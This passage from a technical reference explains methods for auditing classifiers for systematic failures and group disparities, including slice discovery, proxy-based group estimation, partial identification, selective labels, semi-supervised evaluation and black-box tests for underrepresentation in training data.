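Images and texts don't come with a table of attributes. One solution is to group similar cases that the classifier gets wrong, and then work out what they have in common. Domino, an influential method from 2022, works this way. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, adapted it to audit chest X-ray classifiers without their training data. The method assumes that the cases come from K overlapping clusters S₁ to S_K, and adjusts the clusters to maximise

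Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where uᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its true class and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. The factor with uᵢ favours clusters of similar images. The part in square brackets favours clusters whose members share a true class and a prediction, and a higher γ gives it more weight. A cluster of similar images that mostly show ill patients, and that the classifier mostly calls healthy, is a candidate for a failing slice.

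Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure in small classifiers and checked whether the method found them. They measured precision@10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted group. In one test, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data in which healthy patients usually had tubes or other devices. Using images alone, the method scored 0.57, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that takes all the misclassified images. In another, the training data contained very few side views of patients with enlarged hearts, and the method scored 0.62 and the baseline 0.30. Adding the data stored with each scan, which record the view, raised the method's score to at least 0.74.

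When Liu and colleagues instead corrupted 30% of the training labels for one group, only three of seven versions of the method beat the simple baseline. The test set had just 300 images, 20% of them from the failing group, and results improved when Liu and colleagues raised that share to 30%.

Liu and colleagues named each slice by looking for words that were more common in the reports of its misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients of the same class. "Tube" and "line" correctly pointed to the devices. For the corrupted labels, the word was "portable", although the failing group was patients X-rayed from the front. The word was a useful clue because portable machines usually take frontal images, but an auditor who took it literally might have recommended replacing the machines.

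*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bias-to-Text, a method that finds failing groups without clustering. It captions every misclassified image and extracts the most common keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for images and text, to score each keyword by how much better it matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.

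Bias-to-Text was tested on two benchmarks with well-known failures. Waterbirds contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against land or water. Classifiers trained on it tend to rely on the background, so they fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. The usual task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and classifiers often fail on blond men because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. Bias-to-Text found the keyword "man" for blond people in CelebA, and "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds. A keyword such as "species" scored close to zero because it matched correctly and incorrectly classified birds equally well.

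Yu and colleagues tried to make the clusters themselves easier to interpret. They link each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, and define a slice's manifold compactness as the average number of links from a member to other members. They then choose the slice by giving each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on case i (a measure of how wrong it is), and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may not add up to more than a chosen share of the dataset. The first sum favours cases that the classifier gets badly wrong, the second favours cases that are close together, and λ sets the balance.

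Across 886 test settings with planted failures, the method's precision@10 was 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the type of failure, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for Domino. It also did better on compactness, but that is weak evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. For blond people in CelebA, both methods found slices with an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 76% for all blond people. A sample of the new method's slice showed only men, while just over half of Domino's sample were men, which would have made the pattern harder for a person to see in Domino's slice.

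The method also works on text. Yu and colleagues applied it to a classifier that caught 61% of toxic comments on news sites, and found a slice in which it caught only 25%. Most comments in the slice expressed a positive attitude towards minorities, and the classifier seemed to treat that as a sign that a comment was harmless.

### Tagging first and searching afterwards

An auditor can also create the missing table. In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a large language model that can process images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image with a value for each attribute. The search then resembles SliceLine's. It skips slices with fewer than 10 images and removes any slice on which the classifier does better than on a broader one.

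Tagging examples with attributes from a list before grouping them gives every slice a description from the start. Clustering groups the examples first, and the descriptions added afterward can be nonsense. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of setup by banana" as a label that an earlier method produced. However, tagging can't reveal a failure that depends on an attribute missing from the list, whereas clustering might.

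Tagging can also produce more slices than anyone can read. Chen and colleagues tested three models on pictures of five kinds of bear, and counted a combination of three tags as a failing slice if accuracy on it was at least 20 points below average. They found 1,086 failing slices for the older image classifier ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. One of ResNet18's failing slices was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the model confused with polar bears.

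The slices do seem useful. When Chen and colleagues retrained ResNet18 with 500 extra images chosen to match its worst slices, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images. They also found that the worst 10% of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four systems that locate cars and pedestrians in street scenes, which suggests that the scenes in those slices are hard for any system. The overlap among the three bear classifiers was only 31%.

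Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, argue that lists of tags can't express relationships. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. Their method uses phrases instead. A language model suggests phrases describing likely failures, based partly on general knowledge and partly on captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object in the images fits each phrase. The method keeps a phrase if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and it could not decide about cars hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

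To test the method, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to define 21 failures in object detection. They paid for 1,500 hours of work to label examples of these failures and of 21 others in a related task. On object detection, GH-ESD had a precision@10 of 0.73 and HiBug2 had 0.63. GH-ESD produced 102 slices and HiBug2 produced 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched one of the experts' failures, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

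The benchmark was easier than a real audit, because Zhang and colleagues had replaced all errors outside the experts' list with correct answers. The method's test for a trend is also lenient. It accepts a phrase if the error rate rises steeply enough in any one stretch of the ranked objects, even a stretch of only five. Among many short stretches, one will often look steep by chance. A stricter version, based on rank correlation, did about as well.

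Zhang and colleagues also reported precision@10 on the older benchmarks. NICO++ contains objects in various settings, and they planted links between the two at three strengths:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | not reported |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

Domino also achieves a perfect score on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ only about a quarter of its ten top-ranked images belong to the failing group, so a perfect Waterbirds score is no longer impressive. In all three benchmarks, the researchers also knew which failure they were looking for.

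These methods need only the classifier's outputs and some labelled cases. Others, such as *CB-SLICE* (2026), describe failures using the model's internal representations.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

High precision on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a person who looks at a slice will understand the failure. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any failures, and then showed each of 15 computer science students 12 sets of 20 photographs. For each set, the students wrote down the group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

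Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general. They found too few matching photographs for 44 of the 180 descriptions. Of the other 136, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

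The students' confidence in a pattern would have been a poor guide to whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a set from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of such sets. The three students who looked at each set all agreed on what it showed only 25% of the time.

A set can look convincing and still mislead because these methods deliberately collect errors. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 aeroplanes photographed in snow, and misses other aeroplanes at the same 10% rate. A method that groups those 20 photographs together will show a person only the failures and not the 180 snowy aeroplanes that the model recognised, so the person will naturally blame the snow.

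The remedy is to look at every case that fits the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect all of these cases so that an auditor can check a suspicion raised by another method. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built an interactive system where users type in a suspected failure and see how the model does on matching cases, and evaluated it with an expert study and three use cases. Most tests of newer methods, including GH-ESD's, still compare slices with planted failures or experts' lists and don't measure whether people reach correct conclusions. Johnson and colleagues' figures come from students looking at familiar objects, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

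### Confirming a slice on fresh cases

Even a complete slice can look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong for exactly 10% of every group, and an auditor with 5,000 cases checks 1,000 slices of 50 cases each. The average slice contains 5 errors, but each slice has a 0.3% chance of containing 12 or more, so about three of them will. The auditor might then report that the classifier is wrong for 24% of, say, men under 30 with asthma. The Wilson interval for 12 errors in 50 cases runs from 14% to 37%, which seems to rule out the true rate of 10%, but the interval doesn't account for the auditor having checked 999 other slices.

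The auditor therefore has to write down the description, collect new cases that match it, and test the slice on those cases alone. If the true error rate for men under 30 with asthma is 10%, the classifier would probably make about 5 errors among 50 new cases, and the chance of 12 or more is again 0.3%. Because the new test concerns one slice chosen beforehand, it needs no correction for the thousand slices in the search. If the auditor tests five slices this way, the Bonferroni correction is needed only for those five.

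Simultaneous bounds like Cherian and Candès's can protect against chance findings without new data, but only for groups in a collection fixed beforehand. A cluster or keyword found by examining the errors usually isn't in such a collection.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that minimum sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. How unlikely depends heavily on the settings. With α at 0.95, SliceLine's score for the men with asthma would be −3.6, so the search would not report them. With α at 0.99, which Sagadeeva and Boehm also tried, the score would be 0.4, and the search could report them. But at 0.95 the search would also miss a group of 50 with a true error rate of 24%.

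HiBug2's minimum of 10 images offers much less protection. If a classifier is 78% accurate on every kind of image, a random slice of 10 images has about a 5% chance of appearing at least 20 points worse. A search through 10,000 such slices would produce almost 500 false findings. So some of ResNet18's 1,086 failing slices are probably due to chance, though the retraining results suggest that many are real.

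Confirming a smaller gap takes more cases, which an auditor can collect if the group is clearly described. An auditor who can't collect more can split the audit set in half before searching, look for failing groups in one half and test them on the other. Each step then has half as many cases, so the audit will miss more small groups.

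## Auditing when group labels or true outcomes are missing

Operators' records often don't show who belongs to each group or which decisions were wrong. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask credit card or car loan applicants about their race. Auditors can estimate the missing information, but some of the resulting errors will remain however much data they collect.

### Guessing who belongs to a group

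An auditor without group labels can guess them from a proxy, which is recorded information that is related to group membership. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address using census data:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a given racial group. Suppose 60% of people with the person's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and one in 1,000 members of B lives in the person's area, compared with one in 4,000 members of A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.0006 for B and 0.0001 for A, so the person has a 6 in 7 chance (86%) of belonging to B. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same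 race. US regulators used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which ended in a $98 million settlement. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

A proxy can also make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 15% of B and 3% of A. Of the people the auditor labels B, 70% truly belong to B, as do 5% of those the auditor labels A. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured error rates are

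- labelled B: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 3% = 11.4%
- labelled A: 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.6%

The measured gap is 7.8 points instead of 12, which is the true gap multiplied by 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. An auditor who knew both percentages could divide by 0.65 to recover the true gap, but only if the classifier is wrong equally often for the members of B whom the proxy finds and those it misses. That is unlikely when the proxy is an address, because where people live is related to their income, health and many other things a classifier may respond to.

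Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how the bias arises when the two kinds of mistake are related. They studied gaps in approval rates, but the same reasoning applies to error rates. In their examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The auditor can label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, or use the probabilities as weights, so that each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The first two rows of the table are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the other two use different approval rates.

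| Approval in rich area (A, B) | Approval in poor area (A, B) | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |
| 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% | 10 points | 4 points | 1.6 points |

Labels overstate the gap in the first three rows because they count the whole difference between the neighbourhoods as a difference between the groups. In the fourth row, the neighbourhood doesn't affect a person's chances, and labels understate the gap, as in the earlier example. Weights overstate the gap if the lender favours members of B over their neighbours from A, and understate it if the lender favours members of A. An auditor can't assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates, since both are too high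 in the second row and too low in the fourth.

Chen and colleagues then compared both estimates with the truth on about 17 million US mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race. With location as the only proxy, labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them, as in the third row. Raising the probability required to label someone from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, since it did well here only because two opposite biases partly cancelled.

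Weights do give the right answer if the classifier's decisions depend only on information that the auditor also used to estimate group membership, as in the first row. An auditor who knows all the classifier's inputs, and has another dataset that records both those inputs and group membership, can estimate a gap in selection rates without this bias. Estimates of gaps in error rates can still be biased, because people with identical inputs get the same decision, but that decision may be wrong more often for one group than for the other.

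### Reporting a range

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can report every gap that is consistent with the data. This approach is called partial identification, and Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) applied it to audits in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Their auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, and another with proxies and group membership, but can't link the people in the two. For each value of the proxy, the auditor knows what share of people were approved and what share belong to A, but not what share were both. If the known shares are p and q, the unknown share must satisfy

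max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share both approved and in A ≤ min(p, q).

In the table's second row, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to A, so between 43 and 70 of those approved must belong to A. In the poor neighbourhood, the lender approves 27 people, of whom between 0 and 27 could belong to A. A's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%, and B's falls from 57% to 3% as A's rises. The gap could be anything from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's favour. In the first row, the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so the only possible gap is the true one, 40 points.

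The range can be especially uninformative for a classifier that is usually right. In the earlier example with error rates of 15% and 3%, suppose the auditor labels 1,000 people B and 9,000 people A. The classifier makes 438 mistakes, and given the data, all of them or none of them could have affected members of B. B's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 38 points higher than A's to 5 points lower. A larger sample would make these limits more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

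Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, whether they used county, income or both as proxies. Every range included both the true gap and zero. With income as the only proxy, they also tried assuming that people with similar incomes have similar chances of approval within each race. The results then suggested that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but didn't show how large any difference was.

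Kallus and colleagues got clearer results with better proxies when they used data on 4,891 patients to audit a formula for choosing the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Certain gene variants are closely related both to race and to the dose a patient needs. With these variants as proxies, the whole range of possible gaps between Asian patients and others was on one side of zero. Among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear, even when the researchers added information about patients' other medicines.

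If the range of possible disparities includes zero, an auditor would do better to ask some people in the audit set which group they belong to than to collect more proxy data. Even a modest random sample of answers links group membership directly to decisions, which the two separate datasets do not. People who decline to answer may still differ from those who agree.

### When decisions hide outcomes

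Missing outcomes cause a different problem, called the selective labels problem, when the classifier's decisions determine which outcomes the auditor can see. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one group and approves 600, and 540 of those borrowers repay. The auditor can calculate that 90% of approved applicants repaid, but not the true positive rate, which is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approved. Some of the 400 rejected applicants may have been creditworthy. The true positive rate could be anywhere from 57% (540/940), if all of them were, to 100%, if none were, and more records of approved loans would not narrow that range.

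Human decisions can sometimes supply the missing outcomes. For example, lenient loan officers' files contain outcomes for applicants whom stricter colleagues would have rejected. A lender that applies one classifier to everybody has no such files, so someone has to approve some applicants whom the classifier rejected and see whether they repay.

Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, worked out how to audit a classifier's fairness cheaply under partial feedback, where true outcomes are available only for people who received the positive decision. In their model, the auditor has a lender's past records and can also make the lender approve new applicants whom the classifier rejected. Each of these approvals costs a small fee for collecting and checking the applicant's file, plus the lender's loss if the applicant defaults.

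The audit tests for equalized odds, so it compares both true and false positive rates. For group a, the true positive rate is

Pr(approved and creditworthy | group a) / Pr(creditworthy | group a).

The auditor can estimate the numerator from past records alone, since those include outcomes for everyone the lender approved. Only the denominator requires outcomes for rejected applicants. The false positive rate works the same way, but counts people who would default instead of creditworthy ones.

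The simplest method is to lend to every rejected applicant until the auditor has seen enough people with each combination of group and outcome. Das and colleagues' algorithm, RS-Audit, instead handles one group at a time and ignores applicants from the others. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. In each group, 30% of applicants would default. The lender rejects half of each group, and half of those rejected would default. To see 90 defaulters from each group, an auditor needs outcomes for about 300 applicants from B, which takes about 3,000 applicants in total. The simple method lends to all 1,500 rejected applicants, while RS-Audit lends to 150 from each group. If each loan file costs $50 and each default costs $5,000, RS-Audit reduces the total cost from about $3.8 million to $765,000.

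Das and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. They ran simulations on the Adult income data and a set of law school records, where they had everyone's outcome and hid some from their algorithms. The algorithms cost around 50% less than simpler methods. To detect a violation at least 10 points above the tolerance with 95% confidence, the formal guarantee requires about 330,000 people with each combination of group and outcome. In some experiments, they capped this number at 1,000 to save computing time.

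A second algorithm, Exp-Audit, avoids most of the defaults by guessing outcomes. It assumes that, within each group, the characteristics of creditworthy applicants and those of future defaulters follow two distributions of the same known type, such as two bell curves. The algorithm reconstructs both curves from the parts visible among approved applicants. It then needs only a few real outcomes to estimate roughly how common defaulters are. For everyone else, the auditor pays only to see the file and assigns the more likely outcome. The expected loss from defaults therefore doesn't grow as the auditor asks for more precision.

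On the Adult data, Exp-Audit was much cheaper than RS-Audit and slightly less accurate, even though nobody had checked that the data fitted its assumptions. Relying on those assumptions is risky in a real audit, because the algorithm has to extrapolate from people the lender approved to people it rejected. If creditworthy members of B often have unusual work histories that the lender always rejects, the auditor can't learn from the approved applicants that such people exist.

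Both algorithms require a lender that is willing to make the loans, so they suit a regulator or a lender's own compliance team better than an outside researcher. The cost model also leaves out the borrowers, who may end up with debts and a damaged credit record if they default on a loan made for an audit. The auditor may have to wait years to find out who repays.

### Adding unlabelled cases to a few true outcomes

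In other audits, the auditor can find out any case's true outcome but can afford to do so for only a few. A hospital might have thousands of X-rays but only enough money for doctors to confirm 20 diagnoses. Semi-supervised evaluation combines those few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) present one such method, SSME, in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*. It needs scores from several classifiers that do the same task, because a case's scores together give more information about its true class than any one score does.

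SSME treats the scores as a mixture of two overlapping clusters, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients. If s is a patient's list of scores and y is the true class, the method looks for the clusters that maximise

Σ log[P(s | y) P(y)] over labelled cases + Σ log[P(s | ill) P(ill) + P(s | healthy) P(healthy)] over unlabelled cases.

1. Give each unlabelled patient a starting class based on the classifiers' average score. Labelled patients keep their true class throughout.
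2. Estimate the shape and size of each cluster from the patients currently in it.
3. Recalculate each unlabelled patient's probability of being ill from the new clusters, and count the patient partly in each cluster. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Draw a class for each unlabelled patient at random, using the final probabilities. Calculate the classifier's accuracy, or any other measure, as if these classes were true. Repeat the draw many times and average the results.

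With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Averaged over several measures, SSME's error was about a fifth of the error from using the 20 labelled cases alone. With 100 labelled cases, its advantage was much smaller.

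Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance for separate groups of emergency patients in Boston. Compared with using 20 labelled cases alone, SSME reduced the error in these estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. But this is a very weak baseline for group estimates, since a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only two labelled cases on average.

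The results for small groups can be badly misleading, because SSME learns one relationship between scores and true classes from all patients and applies it to every group. Suppose, for example, that an auditor of the hospital tool from the start of this reference has only the tool's decisions and knows precisely that, across all patients, 2.9% of those it doesn't flag and 90.6% of those it flags are ill. Applying these figures to group B's 870 unflagged and 130 flagged patients suggests that the tool missed about 25 ill patients and caught about 118, for a false negative rate of 18%. The true rate is 55%. For group A, the same calculation gives 11% instead of 7%, so a gap of 48 points appears to be less than 7.

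Scores from other classifiers would help if those classifiers recognised disease in B's patients. If they had all learned from similar images and missed the same patients, the estimate would still be wrong. An auditor could fit a separate model for B, but would then have to confirm more diagnoses in B. Unlabelled data don't always help, even with large groups. *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (2017) cites earlier findings that unlabelled data can make estimates worse when the statistical model doesn't fit.

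SSME does not solve the lender's problem either, because it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. This assumption holds when an auditor picks cases to label at random, but approved and rejected applicants are different populations.

### Learning from totals alone

Sometimes an auditor can't query the classifier or see any individual cases. An insurer might publish only how many people in each state its classifier flags as at risk of diabetes, while the government publishes how many people in each state have the disease. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) shows that such totals can be enough to prove that a classifier is inaccurate, unfair or both.

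In one example, half the population lives in a region called Left and half in Right. In Left, 30% of people have a condition and the classifier flags 50%. In Right, 70% have it and the classifier flags 70%. Because the classifier flags more people in Left than have the condition, it must be wrong for at least 20% of people there. Its overall error rate is therefore at least 10%. The error rate can be as low as 10% only if the classifier wrongly flags 2 in 7 healthy people in Left and none in Right.

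Now suppose the classifier satisfies equalized odds, with the same false positive rate f and true positive rate t in both regions. The totals then require

0.7f + 0.3t = 0.5 in Left, and 0.3f + 0.7t = 0.7 in Right.

The only solution is f = 35% and t = 85%, which gives an overall error rate of 25%. If the operator claimed that the classifier had equal error rates in both regions and was 90% accurate, the auditor would know the claim was false without seeing any of its decisions.

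For classifiers that fall between these extremes, Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness as the smallest share of the population that the classifier must treat differently from some common baseline. In the most accurate version of the example, this is 10%: the baseline never flags healthy people, and the classifier departs from it for 2 in 7 of Left's healthy residents. Their algorithm finds the lowest possible value of

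β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error rate

that fits the totals, where β sets how much weight unfairness gets. Running it with different values of β shows how accurate the classifier could be at each level of unfairness.

They applied this to simple classifiers that identify people with cancer from what they type into a search engine, such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the name of a cancer. They compared the share of users identified in each US state with official cancer rates. The number of people treated differently from the baseline was at least 12% of the number who had the disease for breast cancer, and at least 35% for stomach cancer. People in some states may describe their illnesses differently when they search. The bound also depends on how well the search engine's users match the state's population, and the users may be younger or healthier.

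The method works best when there are many groups. Under equalized odds, all groups share the same two unknown error rates, and each group's totals add one equation, so the totals for two groups are usually consistent with a perfectly fair classifier. On the COMPAS data, which had two racial groups, a classifier's true unfairness was 10.4% and the lower bound was 3.3%. On the Adult data, where over 96% of people were in two of the five racial groups, the figures were 4.8% and 0.3%. A low bound is therefore not evidence that a classifier is fair. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) extends the method to classifiers with more than two classes.

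### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

Having an outcome for every person doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, recounted in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future care costs, which health systems treated as a measure of need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

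An audit that uses cost as the true outcome can completely miss a classifier's failure to select sick patients in one group. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A but only $1,250 on patients in group B, who get less treatment. A classifier that perfectly predicts who will cost at least $10,000 a year selects patients in A with five or more conditions and patients in B with eight or more. The audit would find no errors in either group, even though the classifier misses every patient in B with five, six or seven conditions while selecting equally ill patients in A.

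None of the methods for filling in missing outcomes would detect this, because they would all estimate the same wrong outcome more precisely. The auditor needs a second measure, such as diagnoses or test results, and has to check whether people with the same score have similar results on that measure across groups. The second measure can have the same flaw. If patients in B see doctors less often, they will have fewer recorded diagnoses, and a count of chronic conditions will understate how ill they are.

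Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should also establish who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought the recorded outcome represented the real goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu say the choice of target is already a policy decision, and that treating it as a technical detail only protects it from scrutiny. They therefore reject the objection that auditors should test systems and leave policy to legislators, though they agree that auditors shouldn't make policy. An auditor of the health-care algorithm would have had to ask why a program meant for the sickest patients was selecting the most expensive ones.

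## Tracing a failure to its cause without the training set

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health-care algorithm's failure to its cause because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Auditors often know much less. If they report only that the hospital tool misses 55% of ill patients in group B and 7% in group A, the operator can't tell from those percentages what to fix.

### Four explanations for the same gap

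At least four different faults could have produced the hospital tool's gap:

| Possible cause | How it would produce the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The developers used very few images of B, so the tool never learned what the disease looks like there | More images of B |
| Spurious correlation | The tool responds to chest tubes, which ill patients in B rarely have | Training images that break the link between tubes and disease |
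| Noisy labels | Doctors overlooked the disease in many patients in B, so the training data list them as healthy | Corrected labels |
| Harder cases | Patients in B arrive at an earlier stage, when the disease barely shows on an X-ray | A better scanner or a different test |

The wrong remedy can waste a lot of money. If the labels are at fault, thousands of extra images labelled by the same doctors would only reinforce the tool's mistakes. The operator may also prefer the explanation that blames its own work least. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) point out in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* that an operator can dismiss a gap by claiming the task is inherently harder for one group. They also note that the learning algorithm and the choice of input features can cause gaps.

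Auditors can check the "harder cases" explanation by asking people to do the same task. The radiologists in Yang and colleagues' study had much smaller gaps than the chest X-ray model, so harder images probably explain only part of the model's gap. Noisy labels are more difficult to detect because, if the doctors who labelled the training data also labelled the audit set, the model's answers would match their mistakes and the gap could disappear from the results. None of the tests below can identify noisy labels as the cause.

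### Detecting underrepresentation with queries alone

Juarez and colleagues designed a black-box test for the first explanation. They define the problem as a guessing game:

1. A challenger flips a coin to choose between two populations. One has the mix of groups that the training data should have, and in the other, one group is too rare. Within each group, the cases are alike in both populations.
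2. The challenger draws a training set from the chosen population and trains a model on it.
3. The auditor queries the model and guesses which population it came from. The auditor knows the learning algorithm, the size of the training set and the representative population, but not the skewed one.

In a real audit there is only one model and no coin, so the auditor needs something to compare the model with. The test supplies this with comparison models, which the auditor trains on data that they consider representative:

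1. Train a comparison model with the same algorithm as the audited one.
2. Send both models batches of cases with known outcomes. Train a simple classifier, called the attack model, to tell from the average accuracy on a batch which of the two models produced the answers.
3. Measure how much more often the attack model is right on batches from the well-represented group than on batches from the other group.
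4. Repeat the first three steps many times, each time replacing the audited model with another model trained on representative data. This control experiment measures how large a difference can arise by chance.
5. Report underrepresentation if the audited model's difference is larger than 90% of the differences in the control experiment. The false positive rate is then about 10%.

The signal in step 3 comes from overfitting, which makes a model more accurate on cases that resemble its training data. In a simplified version of the test, the auditor attributes every correct answer to the audited model and every wrong one to the comparison model. The share of correct guesses for a group is then

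1/2 + 1/2 × (accuracy near training cases − accuracy elsewhere) × (f_audited − f_comparison),

where f is the share of the group's cases that are close to one of the model's training cases. Suppose both models are 95% accurate near their training cases and 75% accurate elsewhere. The audited model saw only group A, so f is 60% for A and 20% for B. The comparison model saw both groups equally, so f is 40% for each. The auditor guesses correctly 52% of the time for A and 48% of the time for B. Across both groups the figure is exactly 50%, so a test of overall success would find nothing, while the difference between the groups reveals the imbalance. Using whole batches instead of single answers makes this difference much larger.

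Juarez and colleagues tested the method on small models that they had trained on skewed data. In every case, a representative training set would have been split evenly between two groups. The table gives the AUC for telling skewed models from representative ones. The accuracy gap column gives the AUC for an auditor who looks only at the difference in accuracy between the groups.

| Task and underrepresented group | Group's share of training data | AUC-ROC, accuracy gap only | AUC-ROC, full test | Skewed models detected by full test |
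|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from photographs, non-white people | 0% | 99.6% | 79.7% | 64% |
| Sex from celebrity photographs, older people | 0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Warfarin dose, Asian patients | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warfarin dose, Asian patients | 10% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 82% |
| Warfarin dose, Asian patients | 20% | 40.8% | 62.9% | 38% |
| Income, women | 0% | 61.0% | 99.2% | 98% |
| Income, women | 10% | 10.6% | 90.4% | 80% |
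| Income, women | 20% | 0.2% | 70.8% | 41% |
| Income, women | 40% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 15% |

The paper's figure of 80–100% therefore applies to models trained on no members of the group. The test still works fairly well when the group makes up 10% of the training data, but at 40% it does no better than guessing.

The income results also show why an accuracy gap is a poor guide to the training data. A model trained only on men was 79.0% accurate for men and 78.7% for women. When women made up 10% of the training data, the model was slightly more accurate for women. The full test still detected most of these models, but the accuracy gap alone did much better in the first row.

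A positive result means that the group was scarce in the training data, but not that the scarcity caused the gap, because underrepresentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. If the comparison models miss nearly as many ill patients in B as the hospital tool does, despite being trained on plenty of them, then more images of B are unlikely to help. If their gap is much smaller, something about the operator's data or training is probably at fault, though it could be the labels or the chest tubes rather than the number of images of B.

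Juarez and colleagues also checked whether other changes in the training data would set off the test. They mixed photographs from a second source into the training set while keeping equal numbers of young and old faces. The test flagged 8% of these models, close to its false positive rate.

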